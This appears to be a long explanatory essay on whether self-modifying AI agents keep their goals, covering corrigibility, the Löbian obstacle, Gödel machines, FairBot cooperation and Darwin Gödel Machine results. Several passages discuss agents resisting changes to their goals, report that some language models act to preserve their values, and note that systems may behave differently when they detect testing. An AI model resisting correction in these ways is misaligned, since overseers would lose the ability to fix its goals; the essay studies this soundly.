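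Many agents have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying in operation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping with the whole set. Keeping a goal unchanged may likewise serve that goal but not the whole set. An AI may want to run a factory well and also want its owners to have the last word. If the owners ask to change how it runs the factory, the first goal favours refusing and the second favours agreeing. The murder-pill argument still applies to the agent's utility function as a whole, but that function may favour accepting the change.

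Designers have a good reason to want such a function. If they give a realistic agent the wrong goals, it will resist attempts to correct those goals. If an agent's utility function changes as it learns what people value, Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that accept updates. Its strictest condition requires that any agent the AI has reason to create also have a goal that meets the same condition. Yudkowsky's property P refers to itself in the same way. The paper also guards against the opposite problem, an agent that tries to change its own goals. The test for this caps the value the agent puts on a future with new goals at the value of the same future with its old goals. If the cap changes which actions are best, the original goal rewarded tampering. If designers can give an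 advanced AI a goal of this kind, it could be fully rational and still let people change its goals.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, even in the simple case where nobody pays it to change them. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis has to rely on means-rationality because it's supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

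Philosophers have discussed a related question about people. Someone who wants an end but doesn't intend the means they believe necessary is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a wide-scope interpretation, on which the person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. If dropping the end is always allowed, means-rationality doesn't require the person to keep it.

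Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. Nobody offers her any on Monday. That night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never fails to act on a goal she has at the time. Similarly, someone who takes the murder pill kills nobody while he still objects to murder.

A critic in the LessWrong thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with another example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting a necessary means of getting one.

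The paper anticipates this objection and answers that keeping a goal is unlike other means, because losing a goal never makes an agent fail at a goal it still has. The critic responded that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent fails later.

The critic seems right about agents like Yudkowsky. The disagreement depends on what Ronya's goal is about. If she wants to turn down as little cake as possible, she should keep the goal, because she expects to turn down one slice if she abandons it and none if she keeps it. If she only wants never to act against a goal she has at the time, she expects no failures either way. Yudkowsky's preference is like the first goal, because he wants people not to die, and anyone he killed would still be dead even if he no longer minded.

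In the thread, Southan claimed only that AIs would not be irrational if they changed their goals, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title might suggest. He did not predict that they would change them, and he accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons. Unlike hedonistic agents, which have something to gain from easier goals, his agents just have nothing to lose by changing theirs.

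The paper's argument does show that knowing an agent is rational isn't enough to conclude that it will keep its goals. We also need to know that it judges the future by its present goals, a condition Everitt and colleagues had included in their definition of a realistic agent.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

Yudkowsky said only that he wouldn't *knowingly* take the pill. If someone put it in a vitamin bottle, his love of humanity wouldn't stop him from taking it. Likewise, a botched rewrite, faulty hardware or an outsider may change an AI's goals against its wishes. Everitt and colleagues set these dangers aside by assuming that the agent knows what each of its changes will do.

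The AI may not know exactly what its goals are. Omohundro noted that programmers may encode them only implicitly in a complicated algorithm. He expected an AI to study itself and write its goals down clearly before changing anything important, but it could write them down slightly wrong and replace the original goals with the inaccurate version. An AI that strongly wants to keep its goals has a reason to be careful, but it still needs a way to prove that a successor shares them, which is a separate hard problem.

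A rational agent may also risk its goals deliberately. Suppose an AI expects to save 100 lives if it stays as it is. It is offered a rewrite that has a 90% chance of doubling that number and a 10% chance of producing a successor that saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved with the rewrite is 0.9 × 200 = 180, so the AI should accept if it has no safer option. If it then gets nine more offers on the same terms, it should accept those too. The expected number of lives saved rises to about 36,000, while the chance that its goals survive all ten rewrites falls to 35%.

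This conflicts with Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that a Friendly AI never makes a change that might alter its values. An AI that only maximizes expected utility would make such a change whenever the possible gain was large enough. It would demand better odds if a failed rewrite could produce a murderer, and it would often do better to wait for a safer rewrite. But to reach the near-certainty Yudkowsky wanted, it would need either rewrites that are almost risk-free or a utility function that assigns extremely low utility to the AI losing its goals.

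### What would settle the question

Researchers have found that some trained language models act to preserve their existing values. This shows that goal preservation can appear in systems whose developers never wrote down a utility function. The models may have learned this behaviour from human writing, however, rather than reached it through the reasoning in the murder-pill argument. The finding also doesn't establish whether most models would act this way, or whether their values would survive many rewrites.

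The mathematics is clear for agents that meet the conditions of the 2016 theorem, but whether advanced AIs will meet them is an open question. Researchers could test a system by offering it changes to its goals that it would accept or reject depending on whether it scored them by its present or its future goals, as in the murder-pill table. They could vary whether they explain the effects, whether they offer a reward, and whether the change comes all at once or in a hundred small steps like Gandhi's. Omohundro's claim would gain strong support if systems of many designs chose by their present goals more consistently as they became more capable. It would look doubtful if their choices kept changing with the wording or the task. Either result would count for less if the systems could tell they were being tested.

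Theorists could also drop the assumption that an agent knows the effects of its changes to itself, which Everitt and colleagues named as an important next step. It would be useful to know how accurately an agent that wants to keep its goals must predict the effects of a rewrite to be likely to succeed.

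## Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

To keep its goals, an agent also needs a way to recognize successors that share them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which they refined at MIRI workshops with Christiano and Mihály Bárász. Their agent acts only on proof. Such an agent can't approve a successor that works the same way, because it would first have to prove that its own reasoning is reliable, which Löb's theorem (1955) rules out.

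*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives a simple example in which an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The current version is A, and the proposed new version is B.

Both versions reason in a *theory* T, a list of axioms and rules of proof that covers at least ordinary arithmetic. A takes an action only if T proves that the action keeps the file safe, and B follows the same rule. Installing B is one of A's possible actions, so A needs a proof that installing B keeps the file safe. The obvious proof has three lines:

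1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action keeps the file safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action B takes keeps the file safe.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code. The trouble is line 2.

### Why A can't check B's actions one by one

A wouldn't need line 2 if it could predict what B will do. It could list B's actions and prove for itself that each one is safe. This works for a very simple B, but the list soon gets too long. If B receives ten inputs in a row and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion possible sequences, and B may act differently in each.

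The other difficulty is that A can't work out all of B's actions in advance. A wants B because B will find better actions than A can, and A would hardly need B if it could predict them all. MIRI's researchers called reasoning under this limit *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* defines it as reasoning about a cognitive system, especially one very similar to yourself, when you can't predict its exact outputs.

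In the theory of tiling agents, this limit becomes a rule that A's proof may refer to B's actions only in general statements, such as "for every action b that B takes". A therefore has to trust every proof that B might find. A single proof that A can already see causes no trouble, because A can check it and adopt its conclusion.

### Löb's theorem

T can express facts about its own proofs. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can encode it as a whole number, and "T proves this sentence" becomes a statement about numbers. The theorem needs only a few symbols:

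| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ, ψ | Any sentences in the language of T |
| φ → ψ | If φ, then ψ |
| ⊢ φ | T proves φ |
| □φ | The sentence of arithmetic that means "T has a proof of φ" |

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes two symbols for proof. We use ⊢ φ to make a claim about T from outside T. The sentence □φ is in T's own language, so proofs in T can use it.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is this:

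**If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.**

By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only for the sentences φ that it already proves. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ only means that if T can prove φ, then φ is true.

The proof relies on three facts about T:

- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. When a proof exists, T can check it and confirm that it exists.
- **Distribution:** ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "if φ, then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, and T can prove this.
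- **Internal necessitation:** ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T can prove the fact about necessitation for itself.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel showed how to construct, for any φ, a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". In symbols, T proves both ψ → (□ψ → φ) and (□ψ → φ) → ψ.

Now assume that ⊢ □φ → φ. The proof runs as follows:

1. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the way we chose ψ.
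2. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from step 1.
3. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution from step 2.
4. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again, applied to the end of step 3.
5. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
6. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □φ → φ, our assumption.
8. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from steps 6 and 7.
9. ⊢ ψ, because step 8 proves exactly what T takes to be equivalent to ψ.
10. ⊢ □ψ, by necessitation from step 9.
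11. ⊢ φ, from steps 8 and 10.

Only step 7 uses the assumption that T trusts itself about φ. The other steps work for any sentence whatever, including a false one.

### The obstacle

Line 2 of A's argument requires T to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ. T would then prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. Since T also proves that 0 and 1 are different, it would contain a contradiction, and a theory with a contradiction proves every sentence. A's rule would then allow any action, because T would prove that even overwriting the file keeps it safe.

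This is the Löbian obstacle. Levine points out that the case of a false sentence is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

A could try to trust B only about file safety. Let φ be "if B takes action b, the file stays safe". To trust B's proof of φ, A needs T to prove □φ → φ, which says that if φ is provable in T, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves φ, in which case A could have approved action b without relying on B's reasoning.

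*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle outside arithmetic, in the standard logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to describe what an agent knows or believes. In a logic of knowledge, □φ means "the agent knows φ", and a usual axiom is that whatever the agent knows is true. Some logics of belief assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction. Either assumption makes a logic inconsistent if the logic also satisfies the three facts above and allows self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic must give up one of the conditions used in the proof or some of the agent's trust in itself.

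Real machines search only for proofs up to some length, but this limit doesn't offer a practical way around the problem. For any one limit, a consistent T can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 is that short, by checking every candidate. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, however, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols to check. A shorter, general argument that covers every limit at once runs into another version of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch published in 2016.

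*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states Critch's version of Löb's theorem for a sentence φ[k] that may mention the limit k. Suppose T proves, for all k above some number, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length k or less. Then φ[k] has such a proof for every sufficiently large k. Nobody knows exactly how large k has to be in practice. Levine lists a related open problem, which is how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion can be than the proof of its assumption.

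### Restricting what the successor may do

The simplest ways around the obstacle limit the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes one in which B can look for proofs but cannot act. B gives its proofs to A, which decides what to do. A then has to judge only the conclusions it receives, rather than accept all of B's possible conclusions in advance. This resembles Karnofsky's tool and has a similar drawback, since A remains a bottleneck however clever B becomes. For a program that rewrites itself, this approach might mean that it cannot change some parts of its code.

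Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system could use a similar restriction. It accepts an update only if two conditions hold:

- The update comes with a proof that it will keep the file safe until the next replacement.
- The part of the code that checks and installs updates is unchanged, or missing altogether.

The programmers would have to verify that part only once, when they build the first version. They could do this in a stronger theory than the one the system uses, so the obstacle wouldn't stop them. But this approach would prevent the system from ever improving the way it judges updates.

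Milawa, a working theorem prover, lets users replace its whole proof checker if they prove that everything the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. The new checker can be much faster, and nobody has to prove that the old one was right. But nothing new becomes provable, so an agent that used this method could never add a new axiom.

### A descending chain of theories

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can't prove that all its own theorems are true, but it may be able to prove this about a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of arithmetic. T₁ adds to these, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds to T₁ the axioms "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", and so on. Alan Turing studied sequences like this in 1939.

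Suppose A reasons in T₁₀₀. It can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ has an axiom for every conclusion that the successor might reach. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₉₈, and so on. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀, the weakest theory in the chain, so it can still act but can't approve another successor by this method.

A designer who expects a billion rewrites can start at T with the subscript one billion, which is about as easy to write down as T₁₀₀. The fixed limit is therefore less of a problem if someone can predict how many rewrites the AI will need. Starting with an infinite subscript doesn't remove the limit, because an agent using a theory that trusts every Tₙ still has to pick a particular n for its successor, and the chain is finite from then on.

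More awkwardly, each successor's mathematics is weaker than its predecessor's. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that T₉₉ is consistent, but its successor, which uses T₉₉, can't. This may not matter for tasks involving a file or a chessboard, since ordinary engineering rarely needs such strong axioms. But it is the opposite of what we would want from an AI that is supposed to improve itself.

### Parametric polymorphism

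The 2013 paper also describes *parametric polymorphism*, a method that lets every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming languages, where it refers to code that works unchanged for many types of data. Here, a single theory works for many different numbers.

This construction adds to T a symbol K that stands for some whole number the axioms don't identify. For every statement φ(K), it also adds the axiom that if K is greater than 0 and T proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1) is true. Proofs in T can therefore use the fact that T proves a statement, but each time they do, the conclusion is about a number one smaller.

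Let the goal be "the file stays safe through the next K updates". B acts only on a proof in T that this will be so. A reasons like this:

- If K is 0, A needs to show only that the file is safe until the next update, which it can do by checking its own behaviour.
- If K is greater than 0, installing B uses up one update, and the axiom says that B will keep the file safe through K − 1 more. That makes K in all.

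So A proves exactly what B will need to prove about its own successor, and the process can repeat without end.

The theory is also consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. When K is 0, the new axioms require nothing, so they are true. Everything T proves about K is therefore true of 0. The new axioms require only this when K is 1, so they are true for 1 as well. The same reasoning extends to every later number.

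A loses any assurance about the size of K. Since the axioms are true when K is 0, T can't prove that K is at least 1. When B proves a statement that doesn't mention K, such as a fact about prime numbers, A can conclude only that the statement is true or K is 0. Even with its theorem about the file, A can't rule out that the file is safe only until the next update. People who can see that T is true for every value of K can conclude that the file is safe through any number of updates, but the agent can't prove this about itself.

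This makes the method better suited to avoiding things than to getting things done. Suppose the goal is to repair the file within K updates. A can't prove that leaving the repair to B will work, because K may be 0, in which case the repair is already due, so A has to do it itself. That is safer than putting the repair off forever, but an AI that can't delegate a task to its successor loses much of the benefit of having one.

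MIRI's researchers then looked for settings in which agents could tile. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein showed in 2014 that certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove a few convenient properties of their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Soares translated the result to causal graphs, which are diagrams showing how events influence one another. He also simplified the conditions, but the graphs still need a specific structure.

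### An implementation in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the idea in HOL4, a theorem prover based on higher-order logic (HOL). In this logic, users can state and prove facts about functions and sets as well as numbers. Fallenstein and Kumar put one copy of the logic inside another, so that users can state and prove facts about the inner copy in the outer one.

Their program automatically proves statements of the form "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true". To do this, it uses a theorem from earlier work that everything provable in the inner logic is true in every mathematical model of it. It also needs a model in which the inner version of φ means the same as φ does outside. Building this model took around 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

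The outer logic needs an extra axiom for this, because the inner logic is a copy of it. The axiom is that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size so large that one can't reach it from smaller sizes by the usual operations, such as collecting all the subsets of a smaller set. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, don't prove that any such cardinals exist, but set theorists often study what follows if they do.

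If the outer logic assumes one such cardinal, it can prove that the conclusions of proofs assuming none are true. In general, it must assume n + 1 of them, each larger than the last, to do the same for proofs that assume n. This gives another descending chain, in which the number of large cardinals drops at each step, as the subscripts did before.

To go beyond a fixed number of updates, Fallenstein and Kumar used a relative of parametric polymorphism that they call *model polymorphism*. Write L(t) for "there are t of these cardinals, one inside another", and Safe(t, v) for "system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". The operating system accepts a new version v only with a proof that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). One can then verify the first version, v₀:

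1. Prove Safe(0, v₀), which means checking everything in v₀ except its mechanism for installing updates.
2. Observe that Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds if Safe(t, v) holds for every version v that v₀ would accept.
3. Apply the theorem that HOL4 supplies. If the inner logic proves that L(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t, then L(t + 1) really does imply Safe(t, v).
4. Conclude that L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

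Trusting a proof uses up one cardinal, but by the time the new version takes over, there is also one fewer update to cover, so the two changes cancel. The conclusion has the same form as the proof v₀ requires from its successors, so any later version can repeat the argument, even if it has a new mechanism for installing updates.

The guarantee covers any number of updates only if L(t) is true for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar derive this from a much stronger axiom, the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*. Set theorists use this axiom fairly often, and a hidden contradiction in it seems much less likely than a wrong definition of "safe".

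Their program proves the theorems that the operating system would need, but they didn't build the system itself. They left to future work the application of those theorems to a system that actually modifies and verifies itself.

### Later work on gates

Recent papers tend to describe the problem in terms of a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each change an AI proposes to itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all real improvements and nothing else. They also wrote their main proofs in Lean so that a machine can check them.

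For any gate that accepts or rejects proposed successors, there is a program q that defeats it. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and the current program scores 0. When q receives that input, q runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

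A gate that requires proof can still be safe. Suppose it accepts q only if T has a proof, at most a million symbols long, that q scores 1. If T is consistent, the gate rejects q, because if it accepted q, T would prove that q outputs 1 even though a simple calculation would show that q outputs 0. The gate therefore rejects an improvement. T can prove that q is an improvement by working through the gate's whole search, but that proof must be longer than a million symbols. This result limits how many good changes a reliable gate can accept, while Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about the gate's reliability.

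Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by giving the gate a finite list of proposals and running each for a limited time. The gate can then find a proposal that improves the score measured over that time, if the list contains one. But they construct a series of updates in which each update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For example, an update might work better for the million steps that the gate examines and worse after that.

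*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts such a limit. It cites the Löbian obstacle as a reason not to attempt exact self-verification, and instead aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. It mentions probabilistic reasoning as a partial way around the obstacle.

Amin's system of checked changes comes closest to the original hope. In this system, a checker must approve any change to the rules of the checker one level below it. Each level has a limited job, so no level has to verify itself. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection and which combinations of a system and a gate can never work.

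### What this means for real AI

The obstacle applies to an agent A that reasons in one consistent theory T, acts only on proof, and has to approve a successor B that also uses T, without predicting what B will do. A can't use the obvious argument for trusting B. But if everything T proves is true, B will be safe even though A can't prove it. Mathematicians are in much the same position, since most of them rely on axioms that they can't prove consistent without assuming stronger ones.

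An agent that ran into the obstacle would most likely refuse to rewrite itself, which would make it less useful but not unsafe. It would be more dangerous for a designer to fix the problem by giving the agent complete trust in its own theory, since the agent could then prove that anything was safe. The workarounds suggest that there are better options, at least when the goal is to avoid something. They mostly require a few strong axioms and some careful counting, which seems minor compared with the difficulty of defining the goal.

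These results don't apply directly to a trained neural network, which has no list of axioms and produces outputs without first proving anything. Its outputs may contradict each other across conversations, and it may accept two statements without accepting what follows from them. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the three facts about provability, and there is no known reason to think that a network's "beliefs" satisfy any of them. The obstacle therefore doesn't prevent a network from approving its successor, but the positive results about tiling also give no assurance that the approval would be right.

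The results become relevant again if developers make a network submit its proposed changes to a formal proof checker, because the checker uses a theory no matter how the network came up with the proposal. If the network proposes replacing the checker with one that accepts new axioms, the old checker can't show that the new one is reliable unless the old checker's theory is stronger. Someone outside the system would have to decide whether to trust the new axioms.

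## Can an agent act only on what it can prove?

Yudkowsky wanted a proof that an AI would keep its goals each time it rewrote itself. A stricter design would also require a proof that the rewrite, or any other action, is worthwhile. The best-known example is the Gödel machine, one of the toy systems that Yudkowsky's institute cited in 2010.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that runs two programs side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and can begin as any ordinary learning program. A proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the machine's software, including the searcher itself, and carries out a rewrite only after proving that it is useful. The proofs start from six groups of axioms, which describe:

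- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the rewards, including what each computation and action costs;
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it reacts;
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory;
- the machine's initial state, including its own complete program;
- the utility function, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

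Trying every proof in order of length would take far too long, so the searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more of its time. If a program gets a thousandth of the time and needs a million steps, the search takes on the order of a billion steps. Schmidhuber proved that the slowdown for any given program is a constant factor, however hard the problem, but the constant can be enormous. With 10 possible instructions, a program 100 instructions long gets a share of one in 10¹⁰⁰. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it has to find the proof for that rewrite with the slower searcher.

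Before the machine rewrites itself, it must prove that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search. Suppose it has 100 days left and earns 10 points a day. A rewrite would raise this to 11 points a day and end the search, for a total of 1,100. If 5 more days of searching would find a rewrite that earns 12 points a day, waiting yields 5 × 10 + 95 × 12 = 1,190, so the machine should wait. If the better rewrite would take 60 days to find, waiting yields only 1,080, so the machine should switch now.

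Schmidhuber calls every rewrite made under this rule "globally optimal". The value of waiting includes every better rewrite the search might find, so the proof shows that none of them is worth waiting for. The value of switching includes everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better by its current one, so it would refuse the murder pill.

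The claim covers only the rewrites the machine makes, so it would still hold if the machine never found one. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He assumes the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true.

The Löbian obstacle also seems to apply to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. He suggests that the machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. The obvious argument, that a faster searcher finds useful rewrites sooner, assumes that a rewrite is useful whenever the axioms prove it is. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can't establish that in general. Another of his examples avoids the problem. If pressing a lever forever earns the highest possible reward, the machine can prove that it should start pressing and may delete its proof searcher, because no later rewrite could do better.

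Yudkowsky raises a different objection in *Tiling Agents*, where he considers how an agent with limited computing power could choose its rewrites. It can't find the best one, and accepting any that is good enough is too weak a standard. He adds that "Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified". The example with 100 days suggests one reason to agree. The criterion gives a definite answer only if the machine can predict its own search. To prove that 1,100 points beats waiting, the machine needs an upper limit on what the search will find, which is hard to know before searching. If it compares the rewrite only with its current program, it may take the 1,100 points and miss the 1,190.

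*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that its scheme for self-improving language models is equivalent to a Gödel machine and shares its optimality. But the equivalence requires someone to supply axioms and a utility function from outside, and supplying these is the hard part for a real language model.

### The 5 and 10 problem

An agent that chooses by proof also has to reason about actions it won't take, and this can go badly wrong even in a trivial choice. Suppose an agent can read its own code and may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) have it search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

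This looks safe, but given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0 and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.
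5. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent's theory can prove line 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, because P is true. But P doesn't describe what would happen if the agent took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and thinking longer doesn't correct it.

They examine several repairs. The agent could look for short proofs first, which works here because the genuine proof is very short. But in a more complicated world the genuine proof gets longer, while the length of the spurious proof hardly changes. The agent could instead allow for a small chance of acting differently, but its predictions about that case may be absurd. An agent that always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then keep turning left to avoid the other effects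 of such damage.

The agent could also occasionally try each action at random to learn what happens. This often helps, but a rare, unpredictable action can have different results from a habitual one. For example, a security guard might get away with a single unpredictable theft, but an employer who can read his character would never hire him if he stole habitually.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses an agent that defies proofs about its own actions. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the agent can't find such a proof, because it would then do the opposite of what was proved. But a proof of P would quickly lead to one, since taking the $10 really does yield $10, so if P is true, the agent doesn't take it. So if the theory is consistent and the agent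 searches far enough, it can't find a proof of P in time to be misled.

The Gödel machine compares its options differently. One bit in a description of the machine represents whether it switches, and its rule calculates the utility that follows from each value of that bit. This seems to avoid the spurious proof because the calculation treats the bit as free to take either value. But Schmidhuber had already separated the decision from the rest of the world for the machine. Demski and Garrabrant point out that making this separation is most of the problem, and it is harder when the world contains another copy of the agent.

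### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help when an agent faces a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Typically, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a player earns one more point by defecting, so the usual prediction is that both will defect.

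The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but adding a comment to one copy would end the cooperation. Each program could instead run the other to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although the rule seems circular when both follow it. Barasz and colleagues credit a short proof of this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates".

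1. □A → B and □B → A, because this is how the programs work.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The theorem helps here because finding a proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate, so line 3 follows from their code. An agent considering a successor lacks this advantage, because finding a proof that a file is safe doesn't make the file safe. A proof of defection wouldn't make the FairBots defect in the same way, since they defect only when they find no proof of cooperation.

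If the theory proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 points when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects before it cooperates. The table shows how many points each program earns.

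| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger theory for its extra check. FairBot defects against a constant defector because no proof exists that the defector cooperates. Proving this requires assuming that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself.

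These programs can search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves the result for a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do against each other, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

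The two programs cooperate once k is large enough, because the length of the proof they need grows much more slowly than k. Most of the proof is the same for every k, and the rest grows roughly with the number of digits in k. Suppose the fixed part takes a million characters and each digit adds 100. If k is 1,000 characters, the programs can't find the proof, so they defect. If k is 10 million, which has eight digits, the proof takes 1,000,800 characters, so they find it and cooperate. Critch extended the theorem to programs with different code and different limits, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof and searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

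*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation as an example of how agents can respond to each other's code. Another design, ε-grounded FairBot, needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers how well different designs of this kind do against each other.

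This is probably the most encouraging result about agents that act on proof, and it doesn't require them to trust their own theory. But it covers only one simple game, in which each program can read the other's code. Cooperation between programs may also harm everyone else, for instance if two shops' pricing programs cooperate to keep prices high.

### Tests in place of proofs

Nobody had a workable Gödel machine in the years after 2003. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), one became feasible only with agents built on large language models, and the versions that followed no longer required proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that most changes to such an agent cannot in practice be proven beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help the agent with some tasks and confuse it on others. They therefore tested each change instead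 of trying to prove that it would help.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few others.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
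3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it does well, it gets more.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The language model stays fixed while the agents rewrite only the software around it, such as their tools and their way of working. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. They also switched the language model in the best agent from SWE-bench, which is a set of repairs to real software.

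| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), sample of 50 problems | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all problems | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |

These are large gains, and the last two rows suggest that the agents found generally useful tools rather than tricks that suit one model. The Polyglot figures also show that testing can overstate an agent's ability. The best agent scored 38% on the sample that helped to select it but 30.7% on the whole set, probably in part because the top scorer on a small sample has often been lucky.

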